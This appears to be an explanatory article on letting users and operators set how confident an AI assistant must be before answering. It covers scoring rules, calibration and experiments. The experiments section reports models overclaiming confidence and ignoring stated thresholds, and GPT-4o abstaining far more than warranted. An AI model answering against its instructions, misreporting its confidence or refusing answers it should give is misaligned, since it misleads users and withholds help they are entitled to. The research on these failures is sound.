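# Letting users and operators set how confident an AI assistant must be before it answers

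## What an abstention threshold is and where it can be set

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text based on patterns in a very large body of writing. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, in which the assistant declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know", when its answer would probably be wrong. The abstention threshold is the minimum probability of being correct at which the assistant should answer. A higher threshold leads to fewer errors but also fewer answers. Proposals for an adjustable threshold would let the people who use assistants, and the businesses that build products on them, choose where to set it.

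Suppose two people ask the same assistant what year masons finished a town's old bridge. One is filling in a pub quiz sheet, where wrong answers and blanks both score zero. The other is about to order an engraved plaque. The assistant's best candidate is 1471, with a 60% chance of being right. The quiz player wants that answer, and would want it even at 20%. The plaque buyer would rather read "I don't know" and go to the archive. If the threshold is below 0.6, the plaque buyer gets a doubtful date, and if it is above 0.6, the quiz player gets no answer. Over many such questions, a compromise threshold of 0.7 serves neither of them well, because it withholds guesses the quiz player wants and still gives the plaque buyer some answers with nearly a 30% chance of being wrong.

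Businesses differ in the same way. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, contrast a wrong entry in a patient record, which is hard to reverse, with a mislabelled support ticket, which is easy to catch. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, say the right penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the group of users, so they consider it impractical to build real-world harms into one penalty. They propose that the tests used to grade models should state a threshold in the instructions. A single model could then be the best at every threshold, because it could adapt to the number. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does best under some scoring schemes and a bold one under others, so no model short of a perfect one is best for everyone.

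### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query and gives three reasons for it. The question may have no answer or be too ambiguous to have one; answering may conflict with human values, as with a request that endangers somebody; or the model may be too likely to get the answer wrong. An abstention threshold concerns only the likelihood of error. It also makes abstention a yes-or-no decision, although abstention comes in degrees. Wen and colleagues call a reply such as "I can't say, but it might be 1471" partial abstention.

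Applying a threshold requires a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. A language model generates an answer piece by piece, with a probability for each piece given the ones before it. As Alves and Vermeersch point out, none of these is the probability that the whole answer is right, so researchers have to estimate it. Some average the probabilities of the pieces, ask the model to state a percentage, or sample several answers and measure how much they agree. To get a score known as P(True), researchers show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability that the model gives to "true". Others train a small classifier on the model's internal state.

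Such a score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

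*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows that calibration and discrimination are independent, using an example of two answers, one wrong and one right. If both have a confidence of 0.5, calibration is perfect, but no cut-off can separate them. If the wrong one has 0.9 and the right one 0.99, a cut-off at 0.95 separates them perfectly, though the numbers are far too high as probabilities. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

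Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough graded answers, software can map a raw score of 0.9 to how often answers with that score are correct. The mapping keeps the answers in the same order, so it does not change discrimination, as Alves and Vermeersch note. A dial marked in percentages needs good calibration for "90% sure" to mean 90%. It also needs good discrimination, so that turning it up removes errors faster than it removes correct answers.

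### The risk-coverage curve

An abstention threshold affects both coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Together, the two values are the system's operating point.

Suppose a calibrated model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions it receives. With a threshold of *t*, it answers the questions on which its confidence is between *t* and 1, so its coverage is 1 − *t*. Its average confidence on those answers is halfway between *t* and 1, which is (1 + *t*)/2. Because the model is calibrated, this is also its accuracy, so its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is (1 − *t*)/2.

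At *t* = 0 the model answers every question and gets half of them right. At *t* = 0.9 it answers 10% of questions at 95% accuracy. The accuracy is above 90% because 0.9 is the confidence of the weakest answer that passes, and the others have higher confidence. Out of 1,000 questions, the system withholds 900 answers, of which 495 would have been wrong and 405 right. Those 405 are more than four-fifths of the model's correct answers.

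Moving *t* from 0 to 1 and plotting each operating point gives the risk-coverage curve. Here it is a straight line, with selective risk always half of coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains that, for a fixed model and confidence score, the threshold only determines the position on the curve. A user can therefore choose fewer errors or more answers, but getting both requires a different model or confidence score.

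The curve changes with the model's discrimination, even if overall accuracy stays at 50% and calibration stays perfect. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has no useful setting, because it answers every question at thresholds up to 0.5 and none at higher ones. A model whose confidences are only ever 0 or 1 can answer half of the questions without error, while the even-spread model gets a quarter of its answers wrong at the same coverage.

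The curve improves when the model knows more or when the system gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at a fixed coverage, selective risk can fall only because the model generates fewer wrong answers or because the system withholds wrong answers in place of right ones. The paper also shows how easily a change of setting can be mistaken for an improvement. If one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, the first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, which makes the first look better. But the first also answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, against 72% for the second, and the second might be just as accurate if it gave only the 5% of answers in which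 its confidence is highest. Finding out whether it would be requires comparing the two models at the same coverage.

### Three settings that a percentage can stand for

"Set it to 90%" can mean a minimum confidence for each answer, a limit on the error rate among the answers given, or a target share of questions to answer. Under the even-spread model, these settings produce very different assistants.

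| What "90%" means | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence: every answer is at least 90% likely to be right | 0.9 | 10% | 95% |
| Error limit: at most 10% of the answers are wrong | 0.8 | 20% | 90% |
| Target share: the system answers 90% of questions | 0.1 | 90% | 55% |

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that a threshold is the best strategy in three formal versions of the problem. The first sets a penalty for declining to answer, the second seeks the highest coverage under a cap on selective risk, and the third seeks the lowest selective risk at a guaranteed coverage. In each version, the system answers when the expected loss on a question is below a cut-off and declines when it is above, sometimes choosing at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. In the first version, the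 penalty alone determines the cut-off, which works as a minimum confidence. In the other two, the cut-off depends on which questions people ask.

That dependence is easy to overlook, and it can cause serious problems. Suppose half of the incoming questions become so easy that the model is certain of them and always right, while the other half stay spread as before. A minimum confidence of 90% still blocks every answer below 90%. But under an error limit of 10%, the threshold can fall from 0.8 to about 0.44, because the easy questions pull the average error rate down. The system then answers 78% of all questions and gets one in ten of those wrong. Some of its answers are more likely wrong than right, and its error rate on the hard questions it answers is about 28%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in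 Language Models* that a system can stay within its error budget on average while the people who ask about one subject, or ask harder questions, get most of the errors.

A target share can instead make the assistant answer too many questions. Suppose the questions become so hard that the model's confidence never exceeds 80% and is spread evenly below that. With a minimum confidence of 90% or an error limit of 10%, the assistant answers nothing. With a target share of 90%, it still answers 90% of the questions, at 44% accuracy.

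The settings also require different information. A minimum confidence requires only a calibrated score. A target share requires a sample of typical questions with their scores, which don't have to be calibrated because only their ranking matters. An error limit usually requires a sample with known correct answers. In the standard procedure, described by Salem and colleagues, the operator tries a range of cut-offs on the sample and counts the errors among the answers that each lets through. The operator then computes an upper bound on the true error rate for each cut-off, allowing for luck, and keeps the loosest cut-off whose bound is within the limit. Even after 20 correct answers in a row, the upper bound at the usual 95% confidence level is almost 14%.

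A minimum confidence suits the plaque buyer, who has only one question and isn't helped by a good average over other people's questions. A business that has promised its client an error rate needs an error limit. If its staff can check only a certain number of withheld answers a day, a target share may be more practical.

### Where the setting can act

The developer that trains the model, the operator that builds a product on it, and the user who asks the product questions may each want a say in setting the threshold. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, distinguishes operators from users in the same way. OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer".

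The easiest place to set an abstention threshold is in the text the model reads. Kalai and colleagues suggest a sentence that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then states the penalty for mistakes. An operator can put such a sentence in the system message, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and a user can type it into the conversation. If the two set different thresholds, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which gives each instruction a level of authority, directs the model to follow the higher one. However, nothing enforces a stated threshold. It works as intended only if the generation process produces some estimate of the chance of being correct, compares it with the threshold, and ends in an answer or an abstention accordingly.

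Abstention can also be part of the model's training. A developer might reward correct answers, penalise wrong ones and score "I don't know" in between, until the model abstains of its own accord on some questions. Zhang and colleagues stress that a policy trained this way typically has a single operating point. Changing it means training again, which puts it within reach of the developer, or of an operator with the means and the permission to retrain the model. A user's only recourse is to pick another model. (A developer can instead train a model to obey whatever threshold the instructions state, which would return the choice to operators and users.)

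The decision can also be made outside the model. The model always produces an answer, separate software scores it, and the user sees it only if the score meets a threshold. In the arrangement Alves and Vermeersch describe, answers that score too low go to a human reviewer. The threshold is one number in the operator's software, so the operator can change it at any time, set different values for different customers, and reach every point on the curve that the score allows. Users can change it only if the operator builds them a control. Operators may be unable to use some scores, because companies that sell a model as a remote service may not expose the internal states, or even the word probabilities, needed to compute them.

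An assistant may have all of these at once, and one does not cancel another. An external filter can only withhold answers, so if a model abstains on 40% of questions after training, no external threshold will raise coverage above 60%. The quiz player who types "just give me your best guess" may get the model to produce 1471 but still see "I don't know" on the screen, because the operator's filter blocked the answer.

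## From the cost of an error to a threshold

A person setting an abstention threshold may not know whether 80% or 95% is right, but can often say how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer. A short calculation turns that judgement into a threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

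The bridge date has a 60% chance of being right. If a wrong date does as much harm as a right one does good, *L* is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and answering gains 0.2 points on average. If a wrong date does three times as much harm, *L* is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and answering loses 0.6 points on average.

Conversely, a threshold of *t* implies an error penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Somebody who picks 99% because it sounds safe is accepting that one error cancels out 99 correct answers.

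The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule for a pattern recognition system, and Franc and colleagues credit Chow with the model in which errors and rejections each have a cost. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's finding that the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise equals the rejection threshold, which in Chow's version is the highest acceptable chance of error. If that limit is 10%, which is a threshold of 0.9 in the terms used here, withholding ten more answers removes about one error and nine correct answers. This breaks even for someone who thinks an error is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good.

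Exams with negative marking use the same arithmetic. If a test deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A blind guess among five options has a 0.2 chance of being right, so a student who can rule out even one should guess. Kalai and colleagues list tests with such penalties, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. They note that test takers often know the threshold.

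### Stating the threshold in the instructions

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. That makes both *L* and the threshold zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In the 2025 proposal by Kalai and colleagues, each question states a confidence threshold, *t*, and the matching penalty for an error, *t*/(1 − *t*). Earlier researchers had also penalised errors, but they almost never told the model. Kalai and colleagues would apply the change to established tests too, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the prominent tests still reward guessing.

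Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold makes grading fairer, as well as letting one model be best at every threshold. Developers would struggle to agree on the right hidden penalty, much as students might complain about an exam that deducts an unspecified amount for wrong answers. Once the instructions give the threshold, grading is objective even if somebody picked the number at random.

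The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that the ranking of two models can depend on an unstated penalty for errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.08 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of less than 8%. When the researchers told both models that there was no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and was also more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini.

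Kalai and colleagues call the behaviour they want "behavioral calibration". The model does not have to report a probability. It has to give the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident. Suppose the assistant's confidence is 60% for "1471", 85% for "the 1470s" and 97% for "the late fifteenth century". A behaviourally calibrated assistant would give the year at a threshold of 0.5, the decade at 0.75 and the vaguest of the three at 0.9, and would abstain only above 0.97. (Anyone working from the version of September 4, 2025 should correct two slips. It gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, when the formula gives 3, and it describes the ideal model as abstaining when its probability of being correct is *greater* than the target.)

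An auditor can check for behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The auditor then doesn't have to read confidence from word probabilities, which is difficult because a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways. But checking accuracy alone is not enough. If the even-spread model ignored its instructions and always applied a threshold of 0.9, its answers would be 95% accurate at every setting, well above a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.75. The auditor could see the fault only in its coverage, which would stay at 10%.

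Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses a narrower standard. A model is threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being correct exceeds the stated threshold. That probability may be badly wrong, so a model can comply perfectly and still score poorly.

### The 2026 version of the rule

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues mainly use a different scoring rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and an error earns 0. Answering then earns *p* on average, so the model should answer when *p* is greater than *t*. They chose this rule because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. They call a question that states its scoring an "open rubric" question, and say a model has "controllable abstention" if it does well across penalties.

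The two rules rank policies identically at any given threshold. Take a score under the 2026 rule, subtract *t* and divide by 1 − *t*. A correct answer becomes 1, an abstention becomes 0, and an error becomes −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is the 2025 penalty. Every score undergoes the same shift and the same stretch, so the averages do too, and their order stays the same. Here are three policies on 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75:

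| Policy | Average score, abstention earns 0.75 | Average score, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 100: 70 right, 30 wrong | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Answers 60: 54 right, 6 wrong | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Always abstains | 0.75 | 0 |

The equivalence can fail when scores are averaged over several thresholds. As Moon points out, the possible gain over always abstaining shrinks on the 2026 scale as *t* grows. At 0.9, a perfect model scores 1 and a model that never answers scores 0.9. Suppose that on the 2025 scale one model leads another by 0.1 at a threshold of 0.5 and trails it by 0.3 at 0.9, so its average is lower. On the 2026 scale its lead is 0.05 and its deficit is 0.03, so its average is higher.

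The algebra also doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to both wordings in the same way, though a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues suggested similar performance.

The 2026 scale also shows that ranking the outcomes is not enough to set a threshold. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this vague, and every threshold between 0 and 1 is consistent with it.

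### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that abstaining costs nothing, but an abstention may send a customer to a call centre or a document to a human reviewer. Let a correct answer be worth *B*, an error cost *C* and an abstention cost *K*. Answering is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average and abstaining is worth −*K*, so the assistant should answer when *p* is greater than (*C* − *K*)/(*B* + *C*).

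With *B* = 1, *C* = 9 and *K* = 0, the threshold is 0.9. If each abstention loses 2 points, the threshold drops to 0.7. If an abstention loses as many points as an error, the assistant should answer everything. *K* can be negative, because an abstention may prompt a useful check. If the plaque buyer hears "I don't know" and checks the archive, and that check is worth half a point, *K* is −0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.95.

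*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives Chow's rule in terms of these three costs. The largest acceptable chance of error is how much more abstaining costs than a correct answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. In the example, it is 10% when abstaining is free and 30% when abstaining costs 2.

A business could do the same calculation in money. For each query, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) adds up the costs of processing, delay, error and abstention. The price of an error is the amount of money that the organisation deploying the system would consider equivalent to it. A correct answer has no price of its own, so it is the baseline for the other outcomes. If an error costs $10 and an abstention $1, the threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. If an abstention costs $3, the threshold falls to 0.7.

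All of these costs still reduce to a single threshold, so a dial marked in percentages can account for them. An instruction that gives only the penalty for errors leaves out the cost of abstaining, unless its writer has already adjusted the penalty to reflect it.

The threshold also depends on whose values go into the formula. A user who would be harmed by a wrong answer might put *C* at 9 and *K* at 0, and want a threshold of 0.9. The operator may bear only part of that harm, say 3 points, while losing 2 points in staff time for each abstention. With *B* = 1 for both, the operator's best threshold is 0.25. Each threshold is right for the party it serves, so it matters who controls the setting.

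### What a wrong setting costs

If the right threshold is *t* but somebody sets it to *s*, the assistant makes the wrong decision on exactly the questions where its probability of being correct lies between *s* and *t*. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss from each such decision as the distance between that probability and *t*, multiplied by 1 + *L* (or, equivalently, divided by 1 − *t*).

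In the even-spread example, the share of questions affected equals the distance between *s* and *t*, and the confidence on those questions is on average half that distance from the right threshold. The average loss per question is therefore (*s* − *t*)²/(2(1 − *t*)). The best possible average score is (1 − *t*)/2, so the mistake loses a fraction ((*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*))² of it. The table shows the resulting average score per question under the 2025 rule.

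| Right threshold (penalty for an error) | Set to 0 | Set to 0.5 | Set to 0.7 | Set to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.255 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 (1 point) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 (3 points) | −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 (9 points) | −4 | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

With a compromise setting of 0.7, the quiz player loses about half of the available benefit. If the plaque buyer's right threshold is 0.9, that setting leaves them worse off than an assistant that never answers. Because the formula squares the error in the threshold, small errors waste little of the gain, but "small" is relative to the distance between the right threshold and certainty. Setting the threshold 0.1 too low wastes 4% of the gain when the right threshold is 0.5 and all of it when the right threshold is 0.9.

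Setting the threshold too low also has a worse worst case than setting it too high. At worst, a threshold that is too high makes the assistant abstain on every question, which reduces its score to the always-abstain baseline, while one that is too low can push the score far below that. This favors a cautious default when nobody knows the stakes, though a fixed 0.9 would deprive the quiz player of four-fifths of the benefit. The exact figures depend on the even spread. If few questions fall between the chosen threshold and the right one, a wrong setting does little damage.

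### Overconfidence

Even a correct setting can lead the assistant to answer or abstain when it shouldn't, because the setting relies on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Chow's rule is optimal only if those estimates are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice.

Suppose the true probabilities are still spread evenly, but the model's real chance of error is always twice what its confidence score implies. A score of 0.9 then means a real probability of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 acts like 0.8 and the whole gain disappears, as it does at every threshold from 0.5 upwards. If the real chance of error is three times the implied one, a threshold of 0.9 acts like 0.7 and the average score is −0.15, the same as if the user had chosen 0.7. To get a true 90%, the user would have to ask for about 97%,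 and they couldn't tell this from the dial. Recalibrating the score would fix the problem in this example, because the scores still rank the answers perfectly.

Real models can be much further off. Wang and colleagues had ten models state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, then calculated how each would have scored if software had withheld every answer below the correct confidence threshold. For penalties of 10 and above, all ten averaged below zero, from −0.004 for GPT-5-nano to −0.462 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of about 91%, and its expected calibration error was 0.84. The questions are hard enough to make this close to a worst case for overconfidence. But Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, which has more ordinary questions, four frontier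 models also scored lower at stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had always abstained.

### Objections to the scoring rule

The rule treats all errors alike, though some are more serious than others. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the examples of a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, and a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, which is worse, especially if it is too high. They respond that stating the scoring in the question removes the need to judge how serious each error is. They add that tests with unstated but well-chosen penalties could measure whether a model can judge severity for itself, although assessing the different harms is hard.

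That answer works better for a test, where the examiner may choose any penalty, than for a product, where one setting may cover both acronyms and elevators. An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of question, but that fails when some wrong answers to a question are much worse than others. Suppose a correct elevator limit earns 1 point, a limit that is too low loses 1 and a limit that is too high loses 50. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, a 19.5% chance of being too low and a 0.5% chance of being too high is worth giving, with an expected score of about 0.36. If the last two chances were 15% and 5%, the expected score would be −1.85. Both answers are 80% likely to be right, so no threshold on that probability can separate them. The system would also need to estimate how likely each kind of error is.

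Another complaint is that three categories (correct, wrong and abstain) are too few. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and the simplest way to apply the rule is to count the whole response as an error if it contains one falsehood. If it makes 20 independent claims, each 97% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 54%. At a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would have to withhold the entire biography, although every claim in it would pass individually. Kalai and colleagues agree that degrees of error would be more natural here, but defend three categories as a practical improvement on two because they give the model credit for "I don't know". Behavioural calibration also partly addresses the complaint, because a model could drop the doubtful claims and keep the rest.

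Hedging is a milder alternative to abstaining. If the assistant says "I would guess 1471", the quiz player gets a date and the plaque buyer learns that it may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, omitting details and asking questions among the ways to signal uncertainty, and expect that models may eventually match their wording to their confidence. In 2026 they called it desirable to adapt existing tests to such language. That concedes a limitation of the rule, which has no separate score for a hedged answer. A test built on the rule must count "I would guess 1471" as either an answer or an abstention.

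An assistant could instead show the probability and let each reader decide. Moon notes that proper scoring rules, the standard way to grade probability forecasts, are mixtures of scores at single thresholds. An accurate "60%" is therefore useful to readers with any threshold. The quiz player can use the date and the plaque buyer can ignore it, without either changing a setting.

Kalai and colleagues reply that stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. In the 2026 paper, they add that calibration does not prevent false answers, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. They argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

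The complaint about awkward phrasing is minor, since a product can show the probability beside the answer. The argument from inattentive users is stronger, but it depends on how people read these probabilities. For an attentive reader with a calibrated assistant, a displayed probability is at least as useful as a threshold. Displaying it does not protect against overconfidence, which distorts both the probability shown and the filtering by a threshold. When software acts on the answer directly, for example by writing it into a patient record, no reader weighs the probability, so somebody still has to choose a threshold in advance.

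## Experiments that change the stated threshold or penalty

To test whether a model follows the scoring rule, researchers ask it the same questions several times, changing only the threshold or penalty in the instructions, and count how often it abstains. A model that follows the rule would answer fewer questions as the threshold or penalty rises. Several groups ran versions of this experiment in 2025 and 2026. In most of them, models abstained more often at higher thresholds or penalties, though not by the right amount. In one, with penalties of up to 100 points per error, the abstention rate barely changed.

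### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues, who got the flat result, used their RiskEval test on ten models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. They used all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 128 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam.

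The prompt addressed the model as a careful test-taker and gave the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, a stated loss for an error, and 0 for "ABSTAIN". The model then had to give its best answer and a numerical confidence. Only the penalty changed between runs, ranging from 0.1 to 100. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds from about 9% to 99%, but the prompt never gave the threshold, so the model had to work it out from the penalty.

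As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost all the questions. Their stated confidence rightly stayed the same, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but they should have answered fewer questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, while the threshold for answering was at least 91%. Only 26% of its decisions followed the rule, given the confidence it stated.

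A model that answers equally often at every penalty may still be following the rule. On GSM8K, Llama 4 Maverick stated an average confidence of 99.9%, so by its own estimate it was right to answer nearly everything even at a penalty of 100, and over 99% of its decisions at high penalties fitted the rule. The same reasoning accounts for a pattern that Wang and colleagues describe as a shift into unstable behaviour. On the two harder tests, the models' decisions mostly fitted the rule at penalties up to 5, but the fit dropped sharply at penalties of 10 and above. A model that always answers and always reports 90% confidence would produce this pattern without changing its behaviour, because its decisions would fit the rule by luck until the penalty passed 9, where the threshold is 90%, and break it after that.

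To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide the average score by 1 plus the penalty and call the result normalised utility. It equals coverage × (accuracy − threshold), where accuracy is the share of the given answers that are correct. On the 2026 scale of Kalai and colleagues, it is the system's score minus the score for always abstaining. A system that answers everything at 20% accuracy has a normalised utility of −0.71 at a penalty of 10 and −0.79 at a penalty of 100.

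The table compares the models' own decisions with the calculation mentioned earlier, in which software applies the correct threshold to their stated confidence. It gives averages over penalties of 10 and above for half of the models.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | Rule enforced | GPQA Diamond: own decisions | Rule enforced | GSM8K: own decisions | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
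| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, enforcing the rule improved the score of all ten models, and GPT-5-mini's loss shrank from 0.537 to 0.087. Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, and every model still scored below zero because of overconfidence. The comparison is good evidence that the models answered when their own stated confidence was too low, but much weaker evidence that stated confidence can identify which answers are worth giving.

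GPQA Diamond provides a little more evidence on that point, since three of the ten models scored just above zero once software enforced the rule. Even a perfect model could score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100, so a score of 0.007 is less negligible than it looks. But enforcing the rule lowered GPT-5-nano's score on GSM8K, because the model was right far more often than its average stated confidence of 81% implied, and the rule discarded correct answers.

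Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough, but almost nothing changed. They conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer that simple prompting can't easily override. Two prompts are not enough to establish that, especially since both asked for "your best answer", which discourages abstaining, and neither stated the threshold.

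### Thresholds from 0% to 100%

In the Google DeepMind study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) stated the confidence threshold in the prompt as a percentage. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and analysed four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B (from the V3 family) and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when given the option, so their sample leans towards models that abstain readily.

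The study had four phases, and only the last varied a stated threshold. The first three show what the models did without one. In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option and used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale it so that it roughly matched how often such choices were correct. "Confidence" below means this rescaled probability. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

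Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining and a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, yet the accuracy of its remaining answers rose only to 69.1%. Compared with Phase 1, it gave up about 34 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid about 23 wrong ones. Its abstentions depended much more on its confidence than on how hard the question was, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. But its abstentions did not follow its confidence closely. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90, so software that withheld the same number of answers, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, should have achieved a much higher accuracy.

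In Phase 3, the researchers intervened inside Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. A confidence-like signal inside the model therefore helps cause abstention, which is one requirement for following a stated threshold. However, the intervention would be a poor way to set that threshold. Moving from the first extreme to the second almost tripled the number of questions answered but lowered accuracy on them only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions that the model had declined were not much more error-prone than the rest.

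Reasoning models also decline questions selectively. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), they abstained more often on questions they had earlier got wrong than on those they had got right, in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset. This result doesn't show whether a number in the prompt can change how many questions they decline.

In Phase 4 of their study, Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They prompted the model to choose an answer, privately rate from 0 to 100 the probability that an all-knowing "oracle" model would judge it correct, and compare that rating with the threshold. If the rating was higher, the model was to output the number of its answer. If it was lower, the model was to output 5, the option for seeking an oracle's advice.

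Abstention rose with the threshold, and the answers that GPT-4o did give became more accurate. To describe its behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of abstaining for each combination of stated threshold and confidence. The curve has three important parameters:

- The *scale* is the number of points of stated threshold that one extra point of confidence offsets. A compliant model has a scale of 1, and GPT-4o's was 1.80.
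- The *shift* is a constant bias. A compliant model has a shift of 0, and GPT-4o's was −97.6, which is a strong bias towards abstaining.
- The *policy temperature* describes how gradual the change from answering to abstaining is. For a compliant model it is close to 0, because the decision flips at a single point. For GPT-4o it was 31.

Apart from a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, that threshold is about 46%. An equally confident model that complied with the instruction would answer at every threshold below 80%.

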